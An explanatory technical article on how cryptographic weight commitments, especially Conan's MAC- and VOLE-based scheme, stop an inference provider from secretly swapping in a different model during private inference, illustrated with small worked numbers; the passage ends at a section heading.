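# Weight commitments that stop a server from swapping the model in private inference

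## Private inference and the risk of a swapped model

Private inference lets a client run a query, such as a medical scan, through a company's machine-learning model while both sides keep their data private. The company, which the literature calls the server, learns nothing about the query. The client gets the model's answer and learns nothing about the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) beyond what the answer reveals. Mann, Weinert and colleagues explain in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference* that uploading the scan would expose the client's data, while downloading the model would hand over the server's intellectual property. The two parties therefore compute the answer jointly, through a cryptographic protocol.

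A weight commitment is an addition to such a protocol. Before any query arrives, the server sends a short value that ties it to one set of weights, and the later steps hold the server to those weights.

Suppose a clinic pays for version 3 of a diagnostic model because of its published test results. The clinic encrypts a scan, exchanges messages with the server, and decrypts the answer, "benign". It cannot tell from that exchange whether the answer came from version 3, version 2, or a model the provider built cheaply.

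### What a provider could swap in

Most of what researchers know about swaps comes from ordinary, unencrypted services, where a customer requests a language model by name and gets text back. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) list four possible substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, a quantized version (the same weights in fewer bits), a model from another family, and a fine-tuned variant. Smaller or quantized models take less memory. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which fill about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits, while the 70-billion-weight version needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on catching swaps from the returned text, adds older releases to the list and also considers providers who swap on only a fraction of requests. Providers may have motives other than saving money, and Cai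 and colleagues mention some who reroute requests when the right model is under heavy load.

Some servers do seem to swap models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints gave outputs that differed statistically from those of the reference weights. A failed check does not prove that a model was swapped, or that any swap was intentional, and both figures concern services that answer in plain text.

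Private inference changes the list somewhat, because its protocols usually treat the model's architecture as public. In *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023), for example, both parties know the type and dimensions of every layer, and only the weights and the query stay private. The client takes part in computing each layer, so a server running a different architecture would send the wrong number of messages, and they would be the wrong size. If the clinic knows version 3's architecture from an independent source, the provider can only swap in a model with the same architecture: an older version, a badly trained copy, one with coarser weights, or a smaller network padded with zeros. These swaps save the provider training costs or licence fees more than they save protocol time. But if the model is proprietary, the clinic probably learned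 the architecture from the provider, who can claim that version 3 is smaller than it is. The swap then saves computation too, which *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives as a cheating server's motive.

### One layer, in small numbers

A toy layer with two weights, 0.75 and −0.5, is enough to show how the protocol works. When the client's query is (1.5, 1), the layer computes 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.625.

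Cryptographic protocols cannot use these fractions directly because they compute with whole numbers modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. Real protocols use very large primes, but this example uses 101. Fixed-point encoding turns a fraction into such a number by multiplying it by a power of two and rounding down. With a factor of 4, the weights become 3 and −2, and −2 is the same as 99 modulo 101. The upper half of the range stands for negative numbers. The query becomes 6 and 4. The layer's result is then 3 × 6 − 2 × 4 = 10. This includes the factor twice, once from the weights and once from the query, so dividing by 16 gives the correct result, 0.625. To return to a single factor of 4, the protocol divides 10 by 4 and drops the fraction, which leaves 2, representing 0.5.

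So the integer model, the version of the network that uses whole-number arithmetic, outputs 0.5 where the original outputs 0.625. Realistic factors make the gap far smaller, and Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found no loss of accuracy. Still, the two models are different functions, and a commitment fixes the weights of the integer model.

To keep its inputs private, the client encrypts 6 and 4 under its own key with an additively homomorphic encryption scheme. Such a scheme lets anyone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by a known number, without decrypting them. The server knows its own weights, so it can compute an encryption of 3 × 6 − 2 × 4 = 10 from the encryptions of 6 and 4. A client who could read intermediate results would soon work out the weights, so the server adds a random mask, say 40, and returns an encryption of 50.

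The client decrypts 50. The server keeps −40, which is 61 modulo 101. These two numbers are additive secret shares of the result, 10, because 50 + 61 = 111, which is 10 modulo 101. Neither party can work out the 10 from its share alone, because the server drew its mask at random and the client was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 100.

A neural network applies non-linear functions between its linear layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Additions alone cannot compute this, so many protocols switch to garbled circuits, a technique Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s. One party, the garbler, writes the function as a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts it gate by gate. For a single AND gate, the garbler picks two random strings per wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. For each of the four possible input pairs, it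 encrypts the correct output string under the two matching input strings, then shuffles the four ciphertexts. The other party, the evaluator, holds one string for each input wire. With these it can decrypt exactly one of the four ciphertexts, which gives it an output string but does not reveal which bit that string stands for. The evaluator gets the strings for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, which lets a receiver choose one of two messages without learning the other or revealing its choice to the sender.

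In the example, the circuit takes the shares 50 and 61, adds them to get 10 (modulo 101), finds that the number is positive, cuts it to 2 and produces fresh shares, perhaps 77 for the client and 26 for the server (77 + 26 = 103, which is 2 modulo 101). For the next linear layer, the client encrypts its 77, the server adds its 26 under the encryption, and the process repeats. After the last layer, the server sends its share to the client, which adds the two. *Fusion* (Dong, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this combination as the design of DELPHI, a well-known private-inference system. The non-linear steps tend to take the most time. In the survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), they account for over 85% of the running time of one system for language models and about 60% of another's.

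Suppose the server now rounds the weight 0.75 up to 1, as heavier quantization might. The encoded weight is then 4 instead of 3, the masked result is 56 instead of 50, and the layer's final value is 1 instead of 0.5. During the exchange, the client sees only the 56, which an honest server with a different mask would have been just as likely to send. Chen and colleagues list this property, function privacy, among the requirements on the encryption scheme. The returned ciphertext must not reveal which function the server applied, even to the holder of the decryption key. The weights need this protection, but it also hides a swapped model.

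If the server swaps the model, only the final answer changes, and the client can't tell because it doesn't know what the answer should be. A customer of an ordinary service can't detect a swap from a single reply either, as Zhou and colleagues observe, and test queries or fingerprints provide only statistical evidence. Encryption hides the query from the server but gives the client no new information about what the server is running.

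### Cheating, and stopping when someone cheats

A semi-honest party follows every step of the protocol but keeps all the messages and tries to learn more from them than it should. In the example, a semi-honest server would compute the 50 correctly and then study the two ciphertexts for hints about the scan. According to Li and colleagues, the common assumption in work on private inference for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, is that parties are semi-honest.

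A malicious party can deviate from the protocol in any way. It might enter 65 into the garbled circuit instead of its true share, 61, making the sum 14 and the layer's value 0.75. A malicious server might also try to steal the client's input, and Chen and colleagues warn that it could do so while still returning results that look right.

An actively secure protocol, also called maliciously secure, keeps its guarantees against such behaviour. The guarantee is often security with abort, under which the honest party either gets the correct output or stops without one. When the server enters 65, the client halts instead of accepting 0.75. The server can always prevent the client from getting an output by refusing to continue, but it has only a negligible probability of making the client accept a wrong one. Dong and colleagues set that probability at 2<sup>−40</sup> in their experiments, which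 is less than one in a trillion.

"Correct" here means correct for the inputs the two parties chose, and the server's input is the model. Dong and colleagues point out that a server can follow the protocol exactly and still enter a low-quality model.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The simplest commitment is a salted hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The server draws a long random number, called the salt, hashes it together with the encoded weights 3 and 99, and sends the hash to the client. To open the commitment later, the server would reveal the salt and the weights, and the client would hash them again and check that the two hashes match.

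The commitment is binding because, for a good hash function, nobody knows how to find different weights and a salt that give the same hash. It is hiding because of the salt, without which the client could hash all 10,201 possible pairs of weights modulo 101 and see which one matches.

Opening the commitment would reveal the model, though, so the server needs another way to show that it used the committed weights. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a classic small example by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, someone proves that they know a secret exponent. Suppose the secret is 7, and everyone else knows only that 2 raised to the secret exponent leaves the remainder 13 modulo 23.

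1. The prover picks a random number, 4, and sends 2<sup>4</sup> = 16.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The prover answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps, so it can send the remainder modulo 11, which is 3.
4. The verifier checks that 2<sup>3</sup> equals 16 × 13<sup>3</sup> modulo 23. Both sides come to 8.

The random 4 masks the secret in the answer, much as the server's 40 masked the layer's result. Someone who did not know the exponent could prepare for only one of the eleven possible challenges. With numbers of realistic size, the chance of guessing the challenge is negligible.

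A zero-knowledge proof of inference proves a much larger statement, that the server knows weights that match the commitment and produce this output on this input. The proofs that Chen and colleagues survey require the server to see the input, so as they stand they don't work for a client with a private scan. Chen and colleagues' own system therefore commits to the weights with message authentication codes. These are tags that only the client can check, and both parties can carry them through a computation on secret shares.

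### Three claims inside one question

Whether version 3 answered the clinic's query depends on three things:

1. The server used the committed weights.
2. Every client got the same committed weights.
3. The committed weights are the advertised model.

Any of them can fail while the others hold. A server can publish a correct commitment to version 3 and then ignore it when answering queries. It can commit to version 2 for everybody and run version 2 faithfully. Or it can commit to version 3 with an auditor and version 2 with the clinic, and run each as committed, in which case neither would see anything wrong with the protocol.

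Research on proving inference often assumes that the committed weights are those of the advertised model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a low-compute spot check of the server's computation against a commitment to the weights "which we assume has been computed correctly". Treating the commitment as a separate problem is reasonable, but another method must then establish that it matches the advertised model.

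It can also be unclear which model is being advertised, because the provider controls what a model's name refers to. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) retired its V4-Flash model and temporarily routed requests for the old name to V4.1-Flash. It announced the same change for the larger V4-Pro but changed the plan before the scheduled date, according to Yotta Labs (2026). DeepSeek did all this openly, but a program that still requested V4-Flash got different weights under the same name. Zhou and colleagues define service integrity, on the model side, as a limit on how far the distribution of the service's outputs may differ from that of the model the customer contracted for. A client who wants to compare commitments would need a contract that names particular weights.

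The parties need different claims. A clinic that relies on published test results needs all three, since those results are evidence about its own scan only if the tested weights are the ones that ran. Auditors care most that clients get the model they examined. Proving which version of a model is running drew considerable attention for this reason at a May 2026 workshop on AI verification, which the research organisation FAR.AI summarised in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Developers want their weights to stay secret, but evidence that the right weights ran would also help them by exposing tampering by insiders. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties outputs to specific weights. Some clients may not care which model runs. Dong and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, have the client ask for any model that reaches a stated accuracy.

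None of these parties can get the evidence without the provider's help. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences, and customers could not deploy any of the cryptographic or hardware ones on their own.

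## Why an actively secure protocol does not by itself fix the model

Cryptographers define the security of a joint computation by comparing it with an imaginary one. In the imaginary version, which Canetti (2000), in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols*, calls the ideal process, the parties do not communicate with each other at all. Each hands its input to an incorruptible trusted party, who computes the results and hands them back. The list of things the trusted party does is called the ideal functionality. For private inference it is short:

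1. The server sends its weights, W.
2. The client sends its query, x.
3. The trusted party computes M(W, x), the output of architecture M with weights W on query x, and sends it to the client.

Under security with abort, the server may also tell the trusted party to withhold the output.

A real protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, some attack on the ideal process leads to essentially the same outputs. A malicious server can therefore achieve essentially no more against an actively secure protocol than it can in the three steps above. In those steps, it can only choose W and block the output.

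An actively secure protocol guarantees that the client accepts only M(W, x) for the W that the server entered, and that the server learns nothing about x. The server has to enter W without having seen x, so it can't choose W to suit the query. For example, a provider can't look at a scan and then decide that a cheaper model will do. But it can still choose which model to use based on the client or the time of day, or at random.

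The definition does not cover the choice of W. Canetti remarks that, in general, nothing can stop corrupted parties from changing their inputs, which is known as input substitution. Suppose two people want to find out who earns more without revealing their salaries. Even if they run a perfectly secure protocol, one of them can enter a false salary, because the trusted party has no payslip to check it against. More than two decades later, *Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) still lists protection against corrupted inputs among the things that secure computation does not traditionally guarantee.

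Security proofs describe a simulator, a procedure that turns any attack on the real protocol into an attack on the ideal process. In Chen and colleagues' proof for Conan, the simulator extracts whatever weights the malicious server entered and passes them to the trusted party as the server's input. The proof therefore defines W as those weights and has no other "true" model to compare them with.

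### An honest run of the wrong model

Suppose a provider advertises a one-layer model with weights (2, 1), and a client sends the query (3, 4). The advertised model returns 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. If the server enters (1, 0) instead, the client receives 1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = 3.

A plain actively secure protocol accepts both runs. In the second, the server sends exactly the messages that an honest owner of the model (1, 0) would send, and 3 is the correct result for those weights, so the protocol has no deviation to detect. It would stop a server that entered (2, 1) and then tried to pass off 9 as the result, because 9 is wrong for (2, 1).

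The server can substitute a model much cruder than an old version. Many layers add a constant, called a bias, to their result. A server that enters the weights (0, 0) and a bias of 10 returns 10 to every client, whatever the query. A diagnostic service could answer "benign" to every scan in this way, even if the protocol is fully actively secure.

LevioSA and CrypTFlow both withstand cheating. LevioSA follows a general recipe for building actively secure protocols, and CrypTFlow uses trusted hardware. Dong and colleagues point out that both guarantee correct computation but neither checks the quality of the model. They conclude that a general actively secure protocol would also need a way to verify the model's accuracy, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which they consider inefficient.

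Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about SPDZ and its variants, a family of general-purpose actively secure protocols. They write that these protocols protect privacy but cannot ensure that inference runs on the claimed model. They call the missing property integrity, and their definition covers both the correctness of the computation and the identity of the model. SPDZ does ensure that the computation is correct, and elsewhere in the paper they credit general-purpose protocols with this, but it does not verify which model is used.

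Dong and colleagues describe the gap as one of accuracy, so checking that the model is accurate enough would close the gap as they describe it. That check would not help a clinic that wants version 3 in particular, because the server could supply any other model that passes.

### A published hash beside the protocol

Publishing a salted hash of the weights does not fix the model if the server then runs an ordinary semi-honest protocol. In the example, the server publishes a hash of (2, 1) but runs the protocol with (1, 0), and the client receives 3.

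The hash is still binding, so the server cannot open it to (1, 0). But no step of the protocol uses the hash, so the server never has to do so. If an auditor later demands an opening, the server can give a valid one for (2, 1). The auditor then knows which weights the server hashed but has no evidence about which weights it used to answer the query.

The server doesn't even have to run one consistent model. The result is split into two shares, so a server that adds 7 to its own share changes the client's result from 3 to 10.

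Chen and colleagues describe a more damaging attack on protocols such as DELPHI, where the server garbles the circuits for the non-linear steps. Each circuit should give the server an intermediate value minus a random number chosen by the client, so the server sees only a masked value. A malicious server can build the circuit so that both strings that could encode each bit of the client's random number stand for 0. The circuit then subtracts 0, and the server sees the intermediate value unmasked.

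Suppose the value entering the last layer is 10 and that layer doubles it. The server works out the final answer, 20, on its own. It then enters a weight of 0 for the last layer, which makes the two output shares add up to 0, and adds 20 to its share. The client still gets the correct answer, but the server has learned something about the private query. Neither the published hash nor a test of the output would reveal the substituted weight.

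Chen and colleagues raise the attack against systems that add output checks to a semi-honest protocol, and they cite Fusion, by Dong and colleagues, as an example. Fusion relies on that protocol to keep the query private, so the objection is serious for a client mainly worried about privacy.

An actively secure protocol can connect the hash to the computation by recomputing the hash. The server enters its weights and salt, the protocol hashes them, and the client gets an output only if the result equals the published hash. This works for any model, but hashing millions of weights inside a cryptographic protocol is slow. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reports a consistency check up to 10,000 times faster than alternatives based on hashing or on homomorphic commitments, which allow arithmetic on the committed values.

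### Commit once, then infer

Whatever the technique, the goal is a trusted party with a memory. It accepts two commands:

- Commit(W), from the server. The trusted party stores W and tells the client that the server has committed, without revealing W. It accepts this command only once.
- Infer(x), from the client, as often as the client likes. The trusted party computes M(W, x) with the stored W and sends the result to the client, or aborts.

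The server cannot supply weights at the second command. If it committed to (2, 1), the query (3, 4) produces either 10 or an abort, whatever the server does. If it committed to (1, 0), the same query produces 3 every time. The stored weights are the advertised ones only if the server supplied those at Commit.

Cryptographers call a functionality reactive if it keeps state between commands. Lycklama and colleagues use one to define Arc, their framework for auditing private machine learning. In that setting, a party might change its inputs between training, inference and a later audit, by accident or on purpose, so the audit could examine a different model from the one that made the disputed prediction. A single reactive functionality for all three phases prevents this because later phases use the stored values.

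A literal implementation would be one secure computation that never ends. Lycklama and colleagues reject this as impractical because the overhead grows steeply with the number of parties and someone would have to maintain a large secret state for a long time. Arc instead links the phases with short cryptographic receipts.

Computing on committed inputs is much older than private inference with neural networks. Jarecki and Shmatikov (2007), in *Efficient Two-Party Secure Computation on Committed Inputs*, define a functionality that records each committed value under an identifier and notifies all parties that a commitment exists. To start a computation, the party that will receive the output names a circuit and the identifiers of both parties' inputs. If the other party agrees, the functionality evaluates the circuit on the recorded values and delivers the result. This is commit-then-infer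 when the circuit is the model's architecture and the server's recorded values are the weights. The only addition is that the client also commits to its query.

Jarecki and Shmatikov give a practical reason for committing to inputs. If the network fails during an oblivious transfer and the parties restart, a cheating receiver can ask for the sender's other message and end up with both. A commitment to the receiver's choice prevents this. The same problem arises in inference when a server aborts and the client retries, because without a stored W the second attempt may run on a different model.

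Their protocol uses garbled circuits to achieve the functionality and adds zero-knowledge proofs that the garbler built every gate correctly and used the committed inputs. The number of modular exponentiations, which are slow public-key operations, grows in proportion to the number of gates. This means a lot of computation for a neural network. The larger of the two image classifiers that Chen and colleagues test applies about 173,000 ReLUs, each of which takes dozens of gates.

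Conan's general two-party protocol has a similar functionality, which stores an input under an identifier so that later steps can retrieve it. But Chen and colleagues define secure inference as a whole using the one-shot version, which takes W and x together and returns the result. A protocol that let the server enter new weights for every query would also satisfy that definition. In Conan, the underlying stored inputs connect the queries, because the server enters its weights once and each inference refers back to them.

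### Within one query, across queries, across clients

A commitment can bind the server for one query, for all of one client's queries, or for all clients.

Any actively secure protocol already binds the server to one set of weights within a query, because the trusted party in the ideal process receives a single W. Some protocols do this with an explicit commitment. *Communication Complexity and Secure Function Evaluation* outlines the classical method for turning a semi-honest protocol into an actively secure one. Each party first commits to its input, the parties generate the random bits that each will use, and every later message comes with a proof that it is consistent with the committed input and randomness. An actively secure protocol may well contain a commitment to the weights, then, but the server makes a new one at the start of each run and can commit to any weights it likes.

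Binding the server to one set of weights within a query adds little if the network uses each weight only once, because a server that takes some layers from version 2 and others from version 3 has entered a third model. Binding matters more when the network reuses weights. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter all over an image, and a language model uses its weights again for every token, or fragment of text, that it generates. If the protocol treats the whole reply as one computation, the server can't switch partway through from a good model to one that needs less compute.

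The stored W is needed to bind the provider to the same model across one client's queries. Without it, a provider could enter (2, 1) while the clinic runs its acceptance tests and (1, 0) from the next day on, and each run would still be actively secure. It could also swap the model on a random tenth of queries. A stored W also makes earlier evidence about the model reusable. In Conan, the server proves the accuracy of its committed model once, and the proof remains relevant because later queries run on the same weights.

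All clients get the same model only if their commitments agree, and running commit-then-infer separately with each client does not ensure this. Jarecki and Shmatikov's functionality ensures it if the clients name the same identifiers, because it announces commitments to everyone and lets any party request a computation on them. Conan's commitments are specific to each client, so two clients cannot use them to check that they got the same weights unless the commitments are also linked to something public.

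A published commitment to a large model also has to be short. Far more sets of weights exist than short strings, so many different models must share each commitment. The commitment is binding only because finding a second valid opening is computationally infeasible. The commitments in *Communication Complexity and Secure Function Evaluation* rely on the same assumption.

Another line of work restricts inputs to those that somebody has approved. Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues (2022) describe a compiler that adds input authentication to a broad class of protocols based on secret sharing, so that, for example, a party can enter only data that a trusted authority has signed. Communication grows with the logarithm of the input length, but the number of exponentiations each party performs grows in proportion to that length, so a model with a million weights requires on the order of a million exponentiations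 per party.

Lycklama and colleagues mention a version of this for models, in which a regulator signs a hash-based commitment to a model it has certified as fair. Clients can then check that their private predictions came from a certified model. One signature works for every client, but it doesn't necessarily hold the server to one model. If the regulator has certified both version 2 and version 3, the server can use either, unless the signed message includes the version and the protocol checks it.

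## Committing the weights to one client

Conan uses message authentication codes (MACs) for the Commit step. The server receives a tag for each weight, and the client holds the secret keys for checking the tags. Checking a tag takes one multiplication and one addition, so the parties avoid hashing the whole model inside a cryptographic protocol.

### One weight and its tag

All values are again whole numbers modulo a prime p. The client holds a random global key D, which serves for the whole model, and a separate random key K for each weight. The server holds the weight w and its tag M (the letter that stood for the architecture in the last section):

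M = K + D·w modulo p

If p = 101, D = 17, w = 5 and K = 30, the tag is 30 + 17 × 5 = 115, which is 14 modulo 101. To open the commitment, the server would send 5 and 14, and the client would recompute the tag and check that it is 14. In practice, opening a weight would reveal it, so the server opens only the results of calculations on the weights. The tags on these results work in the same way. *Trusted Dealer Model, Active Security* (Orlandi and Scholl, 2023) teaches this scheme as a standard tool. Its use in secure computation goes back at least to *Semi-Homomorphic Encryption and Multiparty Computation* (Bendlin, Damgård and colleagues).

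Suppose the server claims that the weight is 6. The client then expects the tag 30 + 17 × 6 = 132, which reduces to 31, 17 more than the tag the server holds. In general, changing w to w′ adds D·(w′ − w) to the tag. The server knows both w and w′, so finding the new tag is exactly as hard as finding D. If it had a valid tag M′ for w′, it could compute D by dividing M′ − M by w′ − w.

The server's weight and tag give it no information about D, because it doesn't know K. If D were 18, a K of 25 would have produced the same tag, since 25 + 18 × 5 is also 115. For each of the 101 possible values of D, exactly one K would produce this tag, and the client was equally likely to have picked any K. All 101 values of D therefore remain equally likely, and a forgery succeeds with probability 1/101, or 1/p in general. Cryptographers call this bound information-theoretic because it holds however much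 computing power the server has.

The bound stays at 1/p when the client uses one D for a whole model. Orlandi and Scholl leave the proof as an exercise for their students. As with a single weight, for each candidate D, exactly one list of keys fits the server's tags. But every weight needs a fresh K. If the client reused K = 30 for a second weight of 3, the second tag would be 81. The server could then subtract the tags (14 − 81 is 34 modulo 101), divide by 2, the difference between the weights, and get D = 17.

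A 1% chance that cheating succeeds is too high, so real protocols use larger primes. Orlandi and Scholl put the minimum at 40 to 60 bits. Chen and colleagues use a 44-bit prime, which makes the chance of a forgery less than one in eight trillion. After a failed forgery, the server can rule out one value of D, so a client who kept retrying with the same key would give the server more guesses. Even with a million guesses, the server's chance of success would be below one in eight million.

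### How the server gets a tag

Neither party can compute the tag alone, because the client doesn't know w and the server must not learn D or K. The client must not see the tag, because it could then solve for the weight as (14 − 30) / 17, which is 5 modulo 101.

Vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE) solves this problem. *Compressing Vector OLE* (Boyle, Couteau and colleagues, 2022) defines a version in which one party enters two lists of numbers, u and v, and the other enters a single number x. The second party receives x·u + v, calculated entry by entry, and learns nothing else about the lists. The first party learns nothing about x. To produce MACs, the client enters D as x, and the server enters the negatives of the values w as u and their tags M as v. The client then receives M − D·w for each entry, which is K.

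Baum and Scholl (2024), in *ZK Proofs From VOLE and VOLE-in-the-Head*, picture the commitment as a line. For the weight 5, the server holds the line 14 − 5x. The client knows only the secret position x = 17 and the line's height there, which is 30 modulo 101. To change the weight to 6, the server needs a line with slope −6 through the same point. That line is 31 − 6x, but the server can't find it without knowing the secret position.

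The additively homomorphic encryption from the toy layer is enough to build a simple VOLE. The client sends an encryption of D, the server uses it to compute an encryption of M − D·w, and the client decrypts the result to get K. Baum and Scholl describe this approach as requiring a lot of communication, computation or both.

Boyle and colleagues found a way to generate most of the values, tags and keys without communication. The two parties run a short joint protocol that gives each a small seed, and each then expands its seed alone into a long list. The method starts from a list of values that are nearly all zero, so multiplying it by D takes little communication. Both parties then apply the same public linear map, which mixes the few nonzero entries into every position. The equation linking values, tags and keys still holds because the map is linear.

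The mixed values look random to the client if the learning parity with noise assumption holds. This is roughly the assumption that the results of random linear equations look random once a small fraction of them contain errors. Boyle and colleagues estimate that seeds of fewer than 1,000 numbers could expand into a million entries in about 100 milliseconds on a laptop with a graphics processor. Only the seed protocol needs protection against cheating, because the parties exchange no messages after it.

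Baum and Scholl note that the scheme is information-theoretic only after the VOLE setup, and that the setup depends on computational assumptions. A client who could break learning parity with noise might recover the random values that hide the weights.

### From random values to weights

The seeds produce random values, so the server starts with tags on random numbers r instead of on its weights. It commits to a weight w by sending the client w − r, and the client adjusts its key to match.

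Suppose the VOLE gives the server r = 88 with the tag 14, and gives the client the key 33. These fit together, because 33 + 17 × 88 = 1,529, which is 14 modulo 101. The commit step for the weight 5 is then:

1. The server sends 5 − 88 = −83, which is 18 modulo 101.
2. The client subtracts 17 × 18 = 306 from its key. 33 − 306 = −273, which is 30.
3. The server keeps the tag 14 and now uses it for the weight 5.

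This gives the earlier example, with K = 30 and M = 14. Raising the value by 18 adds D × 18 to one part of the sum, and the client subtracts the same amount from the other part, so the tag doesn't change.

The client sees only the 18. If the weight had been 6, an r of 89 would have led to the same message, and every other possible weight also matches exactly one r. Since r looks random, the message reveals nothing about the weight. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026), which uses the same commitments to compare private circuit designs, explains that the client's key reveals nothing either, because it is uniformly random and independent of the committed value.

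A server that sends 19 instead of 18 has committed to 6, and its tag is valid for 6, so it has not forged anything. The simulator in the security proof relies on this. It plays the part of the VOLE, so it knows r and can add the server's message to it. Here, 88 + 18 is 106, which reduces to 5. According to Orlandi and Scholl, security proofs need this masking step because it lets the simulator extract a cheating party's input.

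### Sums and public multiples

The parties can do some arithmetic on authenticated values without exchanging messages. Suppose a second weight is 3, with the key 60 and the tag 60 + 17 × 3 = 111, which is 10 modulo 101. To add the weights, the server adds its tags and the client adds its keys. The sum, 8, has the tag 24 and the key 90, and 90 + 17 × 8 = 226, which is 24 modulo 101. To multiply a weight by a public number, the server multiplies its tag by that number and the client multiplies its key by it. To add a public number, the client adjusts its key as in the commit step.

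These operations are enough for a linear layer with a public query. If the query is (2, 3), the layer computes 2 × 5 + 3 × 3 = 19. The server's tag for the result is 2 × 14 + 3 × 10 = 58, and the client's key is 2 × 30 + 3 × 60 = 240, which is 38 modulo 101. When the server sends 19 and 58, the client computes 38 + 17 × 19 = 361 and checks that this equals 58 modulo 101. The tag reveals nothing beyond the 19, because the client could have computed it from the 19 and its own keys.

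The client checks each tag against the key for the particular weight or sum the server claims to be sending. This addresses a worry Orlandi and Scholl raise, that a server able to calculate new tags from old ones could forge them. The server can produce a valid tag for 8, for example, but it is valid only under the key for the sum. If the server tried to pass off 8 as the first weight, the client would use the key 30 and expect the tag 65, not 24.

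Additions and public multiples therefore require no communication. This matters for neural networks because they consist largely of weighted sums. *ZKBoost* (2026) uses the same property to prove that a company trained a tree-based model correctly. A private query is harder because the client can't give the server its numbers as public multipliers, and products of two authenticated values need a separate check.

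### The one-time cost

The server sends one number modulo p for each weight. In Conan's 44-bit field, that is 5.5 bytes per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights requires sending about 44 gigabytes, nearly three times the model's 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. For Llama-3.1-405B, the traffic would be about 2.2 terabytes. The VOLE seeds add little, since their traffic grows much more slowly than the number of weights.

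Chen and colleagues simulate two networks, which carry 584 and 44 megabytes per second. Sending 44 gigabytes would take about 75 seconds on the faster network and 17 minutes on the slower one. Their own models are far smaller. For the larger of their two image classifiers, the commitment and an accuracy proof covering a single test image together took 129 megabytes and just over 70 seconds on either network.

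The prime has to be 44 bits long to make forgeries unlikely, but the weights don't need that many bits. *QuickSilver*, by Yang, Sarkar and colleagues, describes a variant that keeps the values in a small field and draws only the keys and tags from a larger one. The server then sends numbers of the smaller size, so halving the length of the values would halve the traffic. Every intermediate result in the network must still fit into the smaller field. Chen and colleagues observe that intermediate results are usually much shorter than the 40 bits that their security level requires, which suggests that a smaller field could hold them. The rest of Conan would have to change to work with that field.

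The client must also store a key for every weight, which takes another 44 gigabytes. The server has as many tags for each client, or 44 terabytes for a thousand clients. Instead of storing them, it could regenerate them from its seed when needed, because the commit step leaves them unchanged. The client can't regenerate its keys from its seed alone, since they also depend on the differences the server sent.

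All this happens once per client and model. The client reuses the same D and keys for later queries, so over 10,000 queries the commitment averages 4.4 megabytes of traffic per query. A clinic that sends thousands of scans a year might accept that, but for someone with a single question, the commitment could easily require more traffic than the inference. When the provider releases a new version of the model, the client needs a new commitment.

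Recent protocols reduce the communication. Ng, Rindal and Shah (2026), in *LogVOLE*, identify the list of differences as a main bottleneck and avoid sending it. Their protocol authenticates short digests of the server's list and expands them into tags for the full list, so the communication grows only with a power of the logarithm of the list's length. To prove the product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, their system sends 226 kilobytes and takes about 4 seconds on one thread, while Yang and colleagues reported 25 megabytes and 10 seconds for a product of the same size. The computation still grows with the model's size. At the 12.9 million values per second that Ng and colleagues measured, 8 billion weights would take about ten minutes. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *Pairing-based Succinct Half-Chosen VOLE*, use a different method, whose communication grows roughly with the square root of the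 list's length.

### Evidence for one client only

The commitment binds the server only while D stays secret. A server that learned D = 17 could add 17 to its tag and claim a weight of 6, and it could change every other weight the same way. The client therefore has to protect its key for as long as it uses the commitment. It also can't share the key with other clients, because any of them could pass it to the server.

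For the same reason, the client can't prove anything to an outsider. Suppose the clinic discovers that the provider has been using the wrong model, and shows a court the weight 6, the tag 31 and its keys, 17 and 30. The numbers fit, but the clinic could have calculated the tag itself. It could also take the genuine tag, 14, and claim that its second key was 13, not 30. Since 13 + 17 × 6 = 115, the tag would appear to belong to 6, although the provider committed to 5. The court can't tell an honest client from one who invented the evidence, and an honest provider can't use its tags to clear itself.

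Baum, Braun and colleagues, in *Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge and Post-Quantum Signatures From VOLE-in-the-Head*, call this the main disadvantage of VOLE-based proofs. In their solution, the prover first fixes all its values with ordinary public commitments, and only then does a random challenge determine D. Since D didn't exist when the prover committed, it can be made public afterwards, so anyone can check the proof. Over large fields, this takes about twice the communication of the best VOLE-based proofs for a single verifier. But a prover that has seen D can forge tags under it, so the same D can't protect a model through months of later queries the way the clinic's secret key can.

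Two clients can't discover that they got different models unless they can link their own commitments to a published one. Pooling their keys and all the differences they received would not help, because each set of numbers looks random whichever weights the server chose.

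## Running inference on the committed weights

After the commit step, the server has a tag for every weight and the client has the matching keys. Conan carries these tags through the whole computation, because they would be useless if the parties then ran an ordinary protocol that ignored them. Each layer produces new tags that are valid only if the server used the committed weights, and the client checks them before it accepts an answer.

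The client starts by splitting its query x into two random shares, x<sub>S</sub> for the server and x<sub>C</sub> for itself. It also picks a random tag for x<sub>S</sub>, computes the matching key, and sends the server the share and the tag. Conan keeps every later value in this form, as two shares with a tag on the server's share. The client's share has no tag because Chen and colleagues assume the client is semi-honest.

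### Two products per linear layer

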